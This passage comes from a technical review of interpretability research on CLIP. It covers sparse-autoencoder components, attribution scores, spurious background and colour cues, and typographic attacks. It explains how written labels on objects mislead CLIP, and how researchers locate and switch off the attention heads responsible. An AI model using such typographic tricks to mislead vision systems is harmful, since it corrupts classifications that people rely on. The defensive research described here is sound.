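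The overlap measure, intersection over union, may add a further bias. It divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose the animal fills 20% of a photograph and the map highlights 15% of the photograph, made up of 5% on the animal and 10% on the background. The overlap score is 5/30, or 0.17, for the animal and 10/85, or 0.12, for the background. If errors are classified by the higher score, this one counts as a foreground error even though two thirds of the highlighted area is background.

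The labels do respond somewhat to backgrounds. The share of background errors rose to 15.6% when the team used an image editor to place objects in new settings. The team also ran CCI on the Waterbirds images that CLIP misclassified and found a mean background attention of 0.164, compared with 0.042 for TextSpan, an earlier method. The team presents this in the supplement as a sign that CCI is better at detecting reliance on backgrounds. But the comparison doesn't test whether the background caused those errors. A higher number is better only if it did, and in that case 0.164 seems low.

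The analysis establishes that many of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal are between animals that look alike, which accuracy figures alone can't show. It doesn't show how often the background determined which one CLIP chose. Researchers could test this by blocking the background and measuring the change in the *difference* between the two similarities. In the husky example, "wolf" leads "dog" by 0.01 with the snow and trails it by 0.05 without, so this test would identify the snow as the cause.

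## Tracing a prediction to internal components

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. The classifier may have used the colour of these features, their shape or both.

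Researchers traced the relevance scores through one internal unit at a time and looked up the images in which that unit had contributed most. The unit that contributed most to the flicker prediction responded to dotted textures, which were mainly on the bird's body. Shortcuts are also hard to identify from a relevance map alone. If a map highlights the door of a truck, the model may have recognised the door, a logo on it or the words in the logo.

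Those classifiers were not contrastive. To do something similar with CLIP, researchers need internal units that people can name and a way to measure how much each unit adds to a similarity score.

### Splitting the class token

Individual neurons are poor units for tracing CLIP's predictions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* that each neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Such a neuron's contribution to a prediction therefore doesn't reveal which concept was responsible.

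Researchers can get better units from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of dictionary directions:

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_j a_j\mathbf{v}_j+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_j$ is a component, and its activation $a_j$ measures how strongly it is present in the image. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every image, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the error, the part that the sum does not reproduce. Training minimizes this error while allowing only a few nonzero activations. Because the SAE can use so few components per image, the error is smallest when each component captures a pattern found in many images, such as snow or a printed word.

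Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied this method to several CLIP models. They split the class token into components after the last transformer block, just before CLIP normalises it and projects it into the space shared with text. Their dictionary had 30,000 components, and at most 64 could be active at once. They acknowledge that looking only at the last block may miss relevant processing in earlier layers.

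Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, report that SAE units correspond to single concepts much more cleanly than a model's own neurons. SAEs can also lose very little information. The version that Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) developed reproduces CLIP's vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99. But an accurate reconstruction can still be a sum of components that nobody can interpret. Dreyer and colleagues examined the 17,455 components in CLIP ViT-L/14 that were active on at least 20 images. They measured each component's clarity, meaning how similar its 20 most strongly activating images looked to one another, and found that most components had low clarity. Strongly activating components, which are also more likely to affect predictions, tended to be clearer (the correlation was 0.75).

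### Naming the components

Naming thousands of components by hand is impractical. Dreyer and colleagues instead used a second, smaller model, MobileCLIP-S2, to score how well the images that most activated a component matched each class name in ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The components received 5,363 different labels. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in a dataset, gave fewer than 500 different labels.

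MobileCLIP-S2, the labelling model, is also a contrastive model, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that it may have its own spurious correlations. If it also associates snow with polar bears, it could label a snow component "polar bear", making a shortcut look like correct recognition.

Even a sensible label may describe a component poorly. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe components from the images that activated them most, then use each description to predict which of two new photographs would activate the component more. To make the test hard, they paired photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in the component's activation. For SigLIP 2, a contrastive vision-language model, the predictions were correct 59% to 61% of the time on collections of birds and cars and 71% of the time on ImageNet, compared with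 50% for guessing.

Accuracy rose to between 68% and 70% on the birds and cars, and to 73.5% on ImageNet, when the language model received both examples that strongly activated the component and examples that barely activated it. The weak examples help because the strongest ones often share several properties. If every image that activates a component shows a red bird with stripes, the component may respond to the red, the stripes or the bird.

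A component can also be most active on patches that didn't cause the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in CLIP ViT-L/14 back to the input image. They labelled one component "despair" because it responded to spilled pills together with a frowning face. In one image, the pills caused the activation, but it was highest on a patch of bare floor because attention had moved the information there. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 components in each layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% were most active in places that didn't match the cause.

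### A score for each component

After naming a component, researchers still need to know whether it affected a prediction. The Logit Lens is a simple measure. It passes the component's direction through CLIP's last normalisation and projection, then calculates the cosine similarity $\ell_j$ between the result and the text embedding. This score depends on the component and the text but not on the image, so a snow component has the same score for "wolf" whether the photograph shows a beach or a ski slope.

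Dreyer and colleagues wanted a score for each individual image. They multiplied the component's activation by the slope of the similarity $y$, which is the rate at which $y$ changes as the activation changes:

$$R_j=a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

If the slope stayed constant all the way down to an activation of zero, $R_j$ would be exactly the similarity lost by removing the component. For components of length one, and leaving out CLIP's last normalisation and projection, the formula becomes

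$$R_j=\frac{a_j}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}\left[\ell_j-\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{v}_j)\,y\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score. The second term subtracts a correction because cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the image vector, so strengthening one component reduces the relative weight of all the others. The correction is large when the component already dominates the vector and the image already matches the text well.

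Suppose an image vector has only two components, at right angles to each other, with activations of 3 and 4. The text direction is (0.8, 0.6). The vector's length is 5, and the similarity is (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.96. The attributions are

$$R_1=\tfrac{3}{5}\,(0.8-0.6\times0.96)\approx 0.134,\qquad R_2=\tfrac{4}{5}\,(0.6-0.8\times0.96)\approx -0.134$$

Removing only the first component lowers the similarity from 0.96 to 0.6, and removing only the second lowers it to 0.8. Both components therefore raise the similarity, but the second one's attribution is negative.

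The sign is wrong because the formula estimates the effect of a small change. The image vector has slightly too much of the second component to match the text perfectly, so reducing that component's activation from 4 to 2.25 would raise the similarity to 1. Reducing it further would lower the similarity again, but the slope at 4 reflects only the initial improvement.

The estimate is much more accurate for a weak component. Suppose the activations are 5 and 0.5, and the text direction is (0.6, 0.8). The similarity is 0.677, and removing the weak component lowers it to 0.6, a true loss of 0.077. The attribution is 0.073. The table compares the possible scores for both examples. A negative loss means that removing the component raises the similarity.

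| Activation | Logit Lens | Activation × Logit Lens | Attribution | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.134 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | −0.134 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.073 | −0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

In the second example, multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score makes the strong component look far more important than the weak one, although removing the strong component would improve the match. The correction term puts the two in the right order. In both examples, the attribution ranks the components correctly even where its values have the wrong size or sign.

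The two attributions in each example add up to zero because multiplying all the activations by the same factor doesn't change the direction of the vector, and so doesn't change the similarity. Attributions for real images also add up to zero if the sum includes the constant vector and the error. Unlike the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, these attributions are therefore not shares of the similarity, and a negative one doesn't prove that the component counted against the class.

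A real image vector can have 64 active components, most of which contribute little, so the estimate should usually be close. It is least reliable when one component dominates, which may happen with a strong shortcut. In that case, researchers can set the component's activation to zero and recalculate the similarity.

### Testing the attributions

Dreyer and colleagues tested the attributions with deletion and insertion, removing and restoring components instead of parts of the image. They used 100 ImageNet classes with 50 images each. For deletion, they set the ten highest-ranked components to zero one after another and recorded the image's similarity to the class name.

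They compared their attribution with the Logit Lens, the activation alone, the activation multiplied by the Logit Lens score, a random order, and integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several levels of activation. For CLIP ViT-L/14, their attribution caused the largest drop when they deleted components and the fastest recovery when they restored them. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score worked about as well for deletion but often worse for insertion. Integrated gradients was generally the best method once many components had been deleted, but with ten steps it takes about ten times as much computation.

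Activation alone did not reliably indicate how much a component contributed to the similarity. In the two largest models, the most active component sometimes contributed nothing or even lowered the similarity. The strong component in the second example above fits this pattern.

The choice of images matters when researchers average attributions to find the components important for a whole class. When Dreyer and colleagues averaged over 500 random images instead of images of the class, the Logit Lens performed best and every other method did much worse. A component for dog fur, for example, is inactive in most random images, so its average attribution is near zero. The Logit Lens avoids this problem because it doesn't use images.

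### Finding components that should not matter

The team used the labels and scores to search for suspicious components in two ways. In one search, they looked for components that were strongly active but matched none of the ImageNet-21k class names well. They found components for image captions, watermarks, car logos, clip art, video game scenes, and the letter O together with the digit 0. They used high activation as a proxy for high attribution because they had no particular prediction to explain. The search therefore shows what CLIP encodes, some of which may be useful. A clip art component, for example, is a problem only if it affects predictions unrelated to clip art.

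The other search started from individual predictions. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the team took about 200 training images and calculated the mean and standard deviation of every component's attribution. They then looked for images of other things that had a high similarity to the class name. They flagged any component whose attribution in such an image was more than three standard deviations above the class mean, and inspected the flagged components by hand.

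Suppose a component for printed text has a mean attribution of 0.01 on photographs of iPods, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Suppose also that a photograph of an apple with "iPod" written on it has a high similarity with "iPod", and that the text component's attribution is 0.05. That is eight standard deviations above the mean, so the search flags it.

This procedure is good at finding cues that are unusual for a class, but it can miss shortcuts that CLIP uses on nearly every image of the class. Suppose snow has a mean attribution of 0.05 on photographs of polar bears, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If CLIP mistakes an empty snowy landscape for a polar bear and snow has an attribution of 0.08, that is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The search would not flag snow, because CLIP also uses it as a shortcut in the photographs from which the mean was calculated.

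Applied to CLIP ViT-B/16, the search led to over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may match only part of the name.
- 21 involved printed text in the image.
- 57 involved spurious visual correlations.

About two thirds of the cases therefore came from ambiguous class names. When a photograph of a construction crane matches the prompt "crane", CLIP has linked the word to one of its real meanings, and a clearer prompt may fix the error. A spurious correlation is different because the image doesn't show anything the class name can mean.

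#### Model size and prompts

The team then used the failure cases to test several CLIP models. For each case, they calculated the AUROC for separating true images of the class from the misleading ones. Larger models consistently did better. The table shows how much different wording changed the AUROC, along with standard errors. "Template" means a phrase such as "an image of a …", and "longer description" means the full ImageNet class name, which often adds synonyms.

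| Kind of failure | Template | Longer description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Printed text | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Longer descriptions helped most with ambiguous words. Combining the template with the longer description also helped with printed text. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a few printed letters match a long prompt less closely than a short one. Neither change measurably affected spurious correlations.

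Other prompts might still help. *SAGE* (2025) describes a method that searches for prompts less affected by spurious cues, and reports a good balance between average and worst-group accuracy without further training. Dreyer and colleagues tested general-purpose wording that wasn't chosen to reduce the effect of these cues, so the two findings don't conflict.

### Red skin and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues also studied WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for photographs of skin lesions. They trained a linear classifier on its image embeddings to detect melanoma, using 3,629 images of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions. Two of the most influential components for the answer "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink background. Their average contributions to the output were 4.9% and 2.8%.

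To test whether the classifier depended on this cue, the researchers doubled the red channel of the test images, up to the maximum brightness. Accuracy on melanoma images fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The added red moved predictions towards "not melanoma", as the attributions had suggested. The average of the two accuracies fell by only about 3 points, from 74.3% to 71.4%, even though the classifier now missed about 40% of the melanomas instead of about 20%.

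The experiment is strong evidence that colour affects the diagnosis, but weaker evidence that the background does, because doubling the red channel also reddens the lesion, whose colour may be medically relevant. Reddening only the surrounding skin would test whether the background affects the diagnosis on its own.

The team then tried to make the classifier ignore the cue. They took images of other lesions in which a red component was strongly active, subtracted the average embedding of images in which it was weak, and called the difference $u$. During training, they shifted each embedding $x$ by a random amount along this direction:

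$$x'=x+\alpha\,(p-0.5)\,u$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the shift and was 0.5 in the main experiment. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the shift adds $\alpha(p-0.5)\,w\cdot u$ to the score. This term is noise, so the classifier can reduce its training error by making $w\cdot u$ smaller, which makes it respond less to red.

With the revised classifier, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. One of the red components still had some influence, but it now counted towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the component responds to redness in the lesion itself. The method worked because somebody had recognised the red component as a problem. It left the encoder unchanged, so any other classifier trained on the same encoder could pick up the cue again.

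The component labels remain useful for such classifiers because the classifiers all receive the same vectors. The labels may not remain valid if the encoder is fine-tuned. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and then applied it to a version of CLIP that had undergone standard fine-tuning. Only 19% of the originally active components remained active. The SAE also reconstructed the new embeddings so poorly that a vector of zeros would have given a smaller error. An SAE that fits this badly can't reliably identify the model's concepts, so the result doesn't prove that the model had lost 81% of them. Researchers who want to audit a fine-tuned model probably need to train a new SAE.

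### Text prompts or a trained classifier

Researchers disagree about whether text prompts or trained linear classifiers rely less on shortcuts. Dreyer and colleagues found that text prompts did better than linear classifiers trained on ImageNet embeddings on the failure cases that involved spurious correlations. The classifiers did better on ambiguous words and printed text.

The choice of spurious test cases may have favoured the text prompts. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus et al., 2023) had already documented 50 of these cases in ImageNet. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn these correlations, whereas a text prompt involves no training on ImageNet. For ambiguous words and compound nouns, the choice probably put the prompts at a disadvantage, because the researchers selected images that text prompts had misclassified.

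Dai and Joshi (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*. They argue that CLIP's text embeddings contain so much context that a linear classifier on the image embeddings is the better choice. The table shows their results for a CLIP Vision Transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the small group is blond men. The balanced classifier gives more weight to small groups during training, which requires a group label for every training image.

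| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 90.4% | 35.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Linear classifier | 97.8% | 72.3% | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| Balanced linear classifier | 97.5% | 85.7% | 90.7% | 89.4% |

On Waterbirds, the ordinary linear classifier did far better than the prompts, but the size of this advantage depends on the prompts and the model. Worst-group accuracy with prompts was 41.6% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and 70.1% in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. The second figure is only 2.2 percentage points below the linear classifier's 72.3%.

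Dai and Joshi also measured similarities directly and found that the prompt "a photo of a camel" was more similar to pictures of deserts without camels than to pictures of pastures. The reverse was true for "a photo of a cow". They conclude that the text embedding of "camel" includes information about deserts. The result doesn't establish this, because a similarity score depends on both encoders, and the image embedding of a desert could just as well include information about camels.

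Another experiment suggests that the image embeddings are at least partly responsible. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's image embeddings into 50 concepts and removed those related to the background, but still classified images with text prompts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports a significant improvement after switching off background-related directions in CLIP's weights. Neither method requires a new classifier, so the prompts can work better when the image embedding contains less background information.

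The findings of Dreyer and colleagues and of Dai and Joshi can both be right, partly because Waterbirds is an awkward test for text prompts. The words "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the misleading backgrounds, so a picture of a lake matches part of "waterbird", just as a picture of a pyramid might match part of "Egyptian cat". Some errors on Waterbirds may therefore be compound-noun failures, and Dreyer and colleagues also found that linear classifiers do better on those.

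The two studies also used different measures. Worst-group accuracy depends on where the boundary between the classes lies, and AUROC doesn't. Suppose CLIP classifies an image as a waterbird when its similarity to the "waterbird" prompt minus its similarity to the "landbird" prompt is positive. The bird shifts this difference by 0.03 toward the correct class, the background shifts it by 0.01 toward the class usually found there, and the wording of the prompts lowers it by 0.03 for every image. A waterbird on land then has a difference of 0.03 − 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01, so CLIP misclassifies every such image. A landbird on water has a difference of −0.03 + 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.05. Every waterbird still ranks above every landbird, so the AUROC is 1. A linear classifier learns its own boundary and can correct the constant offset, which would raise worst-group accuracy from 0% to 100% without making the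 model less sensitive to the background.

The most important difference is probably the training data. A linear classifier can learn to ignore a cue only if some of its training images break the usual pairing of cue and label, as a few do in Waterbirds. In CelebA, blond men are rare, and the ordinary classifier recognised fewer than half of them. The balanced classifier reached 89.4% on its worst group with the same embeddings. CLIP had therefore encoded hair colour well enough, but the ordinary classifier had learned to rely on gender as well.

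*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement* fine-tuned CLIP on the usual version of Waterbirds and on another in which every training image showed the bird on its typical background. Fine-tuning is a larger change than training a linear classifier, but it learns from the same labels. On the usual version, worst-group accuracy was 70.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 41.6% for text prompts. On the version with only typical backgrounds, it was 48.8% after fine-tuning and 47.9% for text prompts, so fine-tuning lost nearly all of its advantage.

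## Written words in images: locating a shortcut and switching it off

Component attributions estimate how much each part of a model contributed to a prediction. For printed words, researchers have gone further and switched off the attention heads that carry information about them. Text is the best documented shortcut in CLIP, and the logos on trucks and annotations on X-rays are examples. It is an unusual shortcut because users sometimes want the model to read the text in an image.

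### From one apple to two billion captions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) showed that a written label can override the object in a photograph. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. The Decoder also describes CLIP classifying a dog as a pizza because of the word "pizza", and a poodle as a piggy bank because dollar signs activated a neuron for finance. Researchers call these typographic attacks, which require only pen and paper. OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on images and text together.

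*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) separated CLIP's representation of written words from its representation of visual concepts. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a learned transformation of CLIP's output. This can separate the two kinds of information in the final embedding, but it doesn't reveal which parts of the network produced them. The 2022 paper's photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes became a standard test set, usually called Disentangling.

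CLIP's training data encourages it to read text in images. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that text-recognition software found text in 54.6% of almost 2 billion images from LAION-2B. In 33% of all pairs, the caption repeated at least one word from the image exactly. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which its own counts don't support.) About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% allowing for recognition errors. For pairs like these, matching the words is an easy way to lower the contrastive loss, much like matching the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues planted.

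LAION's creators probably raised this share unintentionally, because they used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs with a similarity below 0.28. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images, the average similarity to the caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over the areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore favoured pairs with matching text. In Conceptual 12M, whose creators filtered by rules instead of CLIP, only 6% of caption words appeared in the image.

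In this way, a shortcut in one model can enter the training data of the next. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B, had an average similarity of 0.368 between a word and an otherwise blank image showing that word, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. Similarities from separately trained models aren't strictly comparable, but the difference fits this explanation.

Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models on different selections of 3 million image-caption pairs. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 20.4% after training on random pairs and 7.1% when every image contained text. Repeating the image's text in the caption did more damage than the text itself. Accuracy was 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated it, and 1.2% when every word of every caption appeared in the image. Some of this drop may have other causes, since captions that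 only repeat the image's text also tend to be shorter.

### Finding the heads by their attention

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about words written in an image. The researchers added a wrong class name to images from ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and trained linear probes on the class token after each layer. In the final layer, the probes identified the added word with over 99% accuracy in all the models tested. Accuracy for the word was low in early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, while accuracy for the object rose gradually. The gains in word accuracy came from the attention layers, so the researchers searched among the attention heads.

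They scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text. For this they took 10,000 photographs with little or no text and added words to the bottom two rows of patches. If $A_t(x)$ is the class token's attention to patch $t$ in image $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches with text, the head's score is

$$T=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in M}A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}$$

The sums over patches exclude the class token's attention to itself. A head that puts 0.2 of its attention on the class token, 0.6 on the text and 0.2 on the rest of the image adds 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to its score. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a head with evenly spread attention would add only 0.14.

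Dyslexify then goes down the list of heads, starting with the highest score. It sets each head's contribution to the class token to zero and keeps the change if accuracy on the images with added words improves. It stops when accuracy on clean images would drop by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help.

The table shows the results on ImageNet-100 in percent. The "text blurred" column comes from a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and blurs them before CLIP receives the image.

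| Model | Heads removed | Added words: original | Added words: Dyslexify | Added words: text blurred | Clean: original | Clean: Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

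Removing these few heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points. Hufe and colleagues report removing 4.5% to 10.1% of heads, but their totals imply 12 heads per layer in every model. The larger models have 16, so their true shares are probably lower. The method also produced gains of 9 to 31 points across three test sets of photographs of real handwritten notes. The largest loss on clean images was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on an aircraft dataset.

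Blurring worked better for every model and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues point out that it requires running a text detector on every image and doesn't explain how CLIP works. But it does show roughly how much accuracy CLIP can recover once the words are unreadable. Dyslexify achieved 92% of the gain from blurring for ViT-B but only 67% for ViT-G, so other parts of the larger model probably carry information about the text too.

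### Removing components instead of heads

Joseph and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and selected components that were much more active on images with added words than on the same images without them. They also selected any components that pointed in similar directions to these. They then switched off all 495 selected components, out of 49,152, by setting them to zero.

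Accuracy rose from 54% to 79% on Disentangling and also improved on two other sets of typographic attacks, from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 63% to 67% on PAINT. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token to put before the class name, did better on Disentangling (83%) and RTA-100 (73%), although Joseph and colleagues describe their own results as state of the art. It scored 66% on PAINT, but that set has only about 110 images, so the one-point difference is about one image. Combining the two methods gave 88% on Disentangling.

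The same approach worked much less well on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, with the best choice of layer, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. It reached 36.6% when the researchers accepted losses of up to 4 points in the other groups. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds become entangled with other features as they pass through the network. Written words may therefore be unusually easy to isolate, and researchers may not be able to remove other shortcuts as cleanly.

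### A dictionary for each head

Dyslexify chooses heads by where they attend. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that a head can attend to a text patch without passing on the text. So they used a transcoder to examine what each head passes on. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reproduces a later vector instead of its own input.

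Their transcoder has a separate dictionary for each attention head. The components from all the heads in a layer predict what that layer's attention stage adds to the class token. Because each component draws on only one head, the researchers can judge a head by its components. They trained transcoders for the last fifth of each model's layers, using ImageNet images without labels.

Their first measure, the Clarity Score, puts a number on a component's clarity, which Dreyer and colleagues also measured. It is the average cosine similarity between the $N$ images that most activate the component, where $u_i$ is the CLIP embedding of image $i$, scaled to length one:

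$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}u_i\cdot u_j$$

A component that responds to mallards has a high score because its images all show mallards. A component for text might respond to a product label, a book cover and a watermark, which have little else in common, so its score is lower. Liu and colleagues show examples from ViT-B/16 in which two object components scored about 0.7 and two text components about 0.25. They averaged the scores for each head and selected the heads whose average was more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

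Their second measure, the text attribution score, uses images with text added in a known place. Let $a_t$ be the class token's attention to token $t$, and let $g_t$ be how well the content that the head takes from that token matches the component. The component's activation is $b=\sum_t a_t g_t$. If $s_t$ is the attention score before the softmax, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_t}=a_t\,(g_t-b)$$

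The slope is positive when more attention to the token would strengthen the component. The text attribution score (TAS) averages the positive slopes over the text patches $M$, counting negative ones as zero. TAS′ is the same average over the patches without text, and the normalised score compares the two:

$$\mathrm{TAS}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t\in M}\max\left(0,\ a_t(g_t-b)\right),\qquad \mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{\mathrm{TAS}}{\mathrm{TAS}+\mathrm{TAS}'}$$

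Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to a text patch, 0.4 to an object patch and 0.2 to the class token, with matches of 4, 3 and 0. The activation is 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.8. The slopes are 0.4 × (4 − 2.8) = 0.48 for the text and 0.4 × (3 − 2.8) = 0.08 for the object, so nTAS is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) ≈ 0.86. Dyslexify's attention share would be only 0.5, because the head attends equally to both patches.

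In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues moved all of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, so these heads could no longer bring in information from the image. They also built an adaptive version, which does this only when a head is unusually active. It measures the size $\varphi(x)$ of the head's contribution for image $x$ and switches the head off if

$$\frac{\varphi(x)-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

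Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\varphi$ on images without text, and $\theta$ is a threshold chosen for each model.

The table shows object accuracy in percent, averaged over five CLIP models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. Text-D is a set of ImageNet-100 images to which an image editor added text in forms such as neon signs and billboards.

| Method | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT | Text-D | Clean |
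|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 67.8 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 63.7 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Clarity Score | 82.4 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| nTAS | 75.8 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Clarity Score, adaptive | 76.8 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 74.8 | 81.4 |
| nTAS, adaptive | 73.0 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 81.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 46.9% is in percentage points and comes from ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The smallest gain, for ViT-L/14 on PAINT with the adaptive version of nTAS, was 2.7 points and not statistically significant. The clean-accuracy loss of up to 1% is an average over the five models. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with heads chosen by Clarity Score, but the adaptive version reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

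The comparison with earlier methods is inexact. The percentages for individual models on Disentangling suggest that Liu and colleagues' methods were tested on 160 images, but Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix on 180. Hufe and colleagues also reported a higher average for Dyslexify on this set, 70.7%, when they used more data to choose the heads. The new method still appears to be better on Disentangling, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

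#### How much the dictionaries contribute

Separate dictionaries matter mainly for the Clarity Score. Liu and colleagues switched off heads one at a time and checked how well each score predicted the effect on accuracy. For ViT-B/16, the Clarity Score's rank correlation with that effect was 0.71 with separate dictionaries and 0.49 with one shared dictionary. For nTAS, the shared dictionary worked about as well, and a simple gradient measure without a dictionary worked slightly better. A developer who only wants a defence may not need the dictionaries, although they help show what a head responds to.

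Another weakness of the Clarity Score is that it uses CLIP to measure how similar images are. If many images contain the same word, CLIP may rate them as similar because of the word, and a text component then looks like an object component. When the researchers added words from a set of only five to the images, the score's correlation with the effect of switching off heads fell from 0.61 to 0.17 for ViT-B/16, and from 0.28 to zero for ViT-H/14. The correlation stayed at 0.59 and 0.28 when they used DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, to compare the same kind of top-activating images. An audit of CLIP is therefore safer if it doesn't rely on CLIP to measure similarity.

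### What switching off adds to a heat map

A heat map of the apple might highlight the note, but it wouldn't show what CLIP would answer without that information. The claim that particular heads carry the written word can be tested by switching those heads off. As the claim predicts, this made CLIP name the correct object more often and the written word less often, while barely changing its accuracy on clean images.

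The effect might still come from disturbing the network in general, so Liu and colleagues also switched off random heads. For each model, they drew 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. On images with added text, switching off these sets changed accuracy by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads chosen by Clarity Score raised accuracy on Text-D by 12.8 to 23.3 points, more than the best random set for every model, though by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14.

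Hufe and colleagues also changed the heads' behaviour gradually. Attacks became less effective as they moved more of the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself, and more effective as they moved it the other way. The effect is less likely to be accidental because the intervention can increase the reliance on text as well as reduce it.

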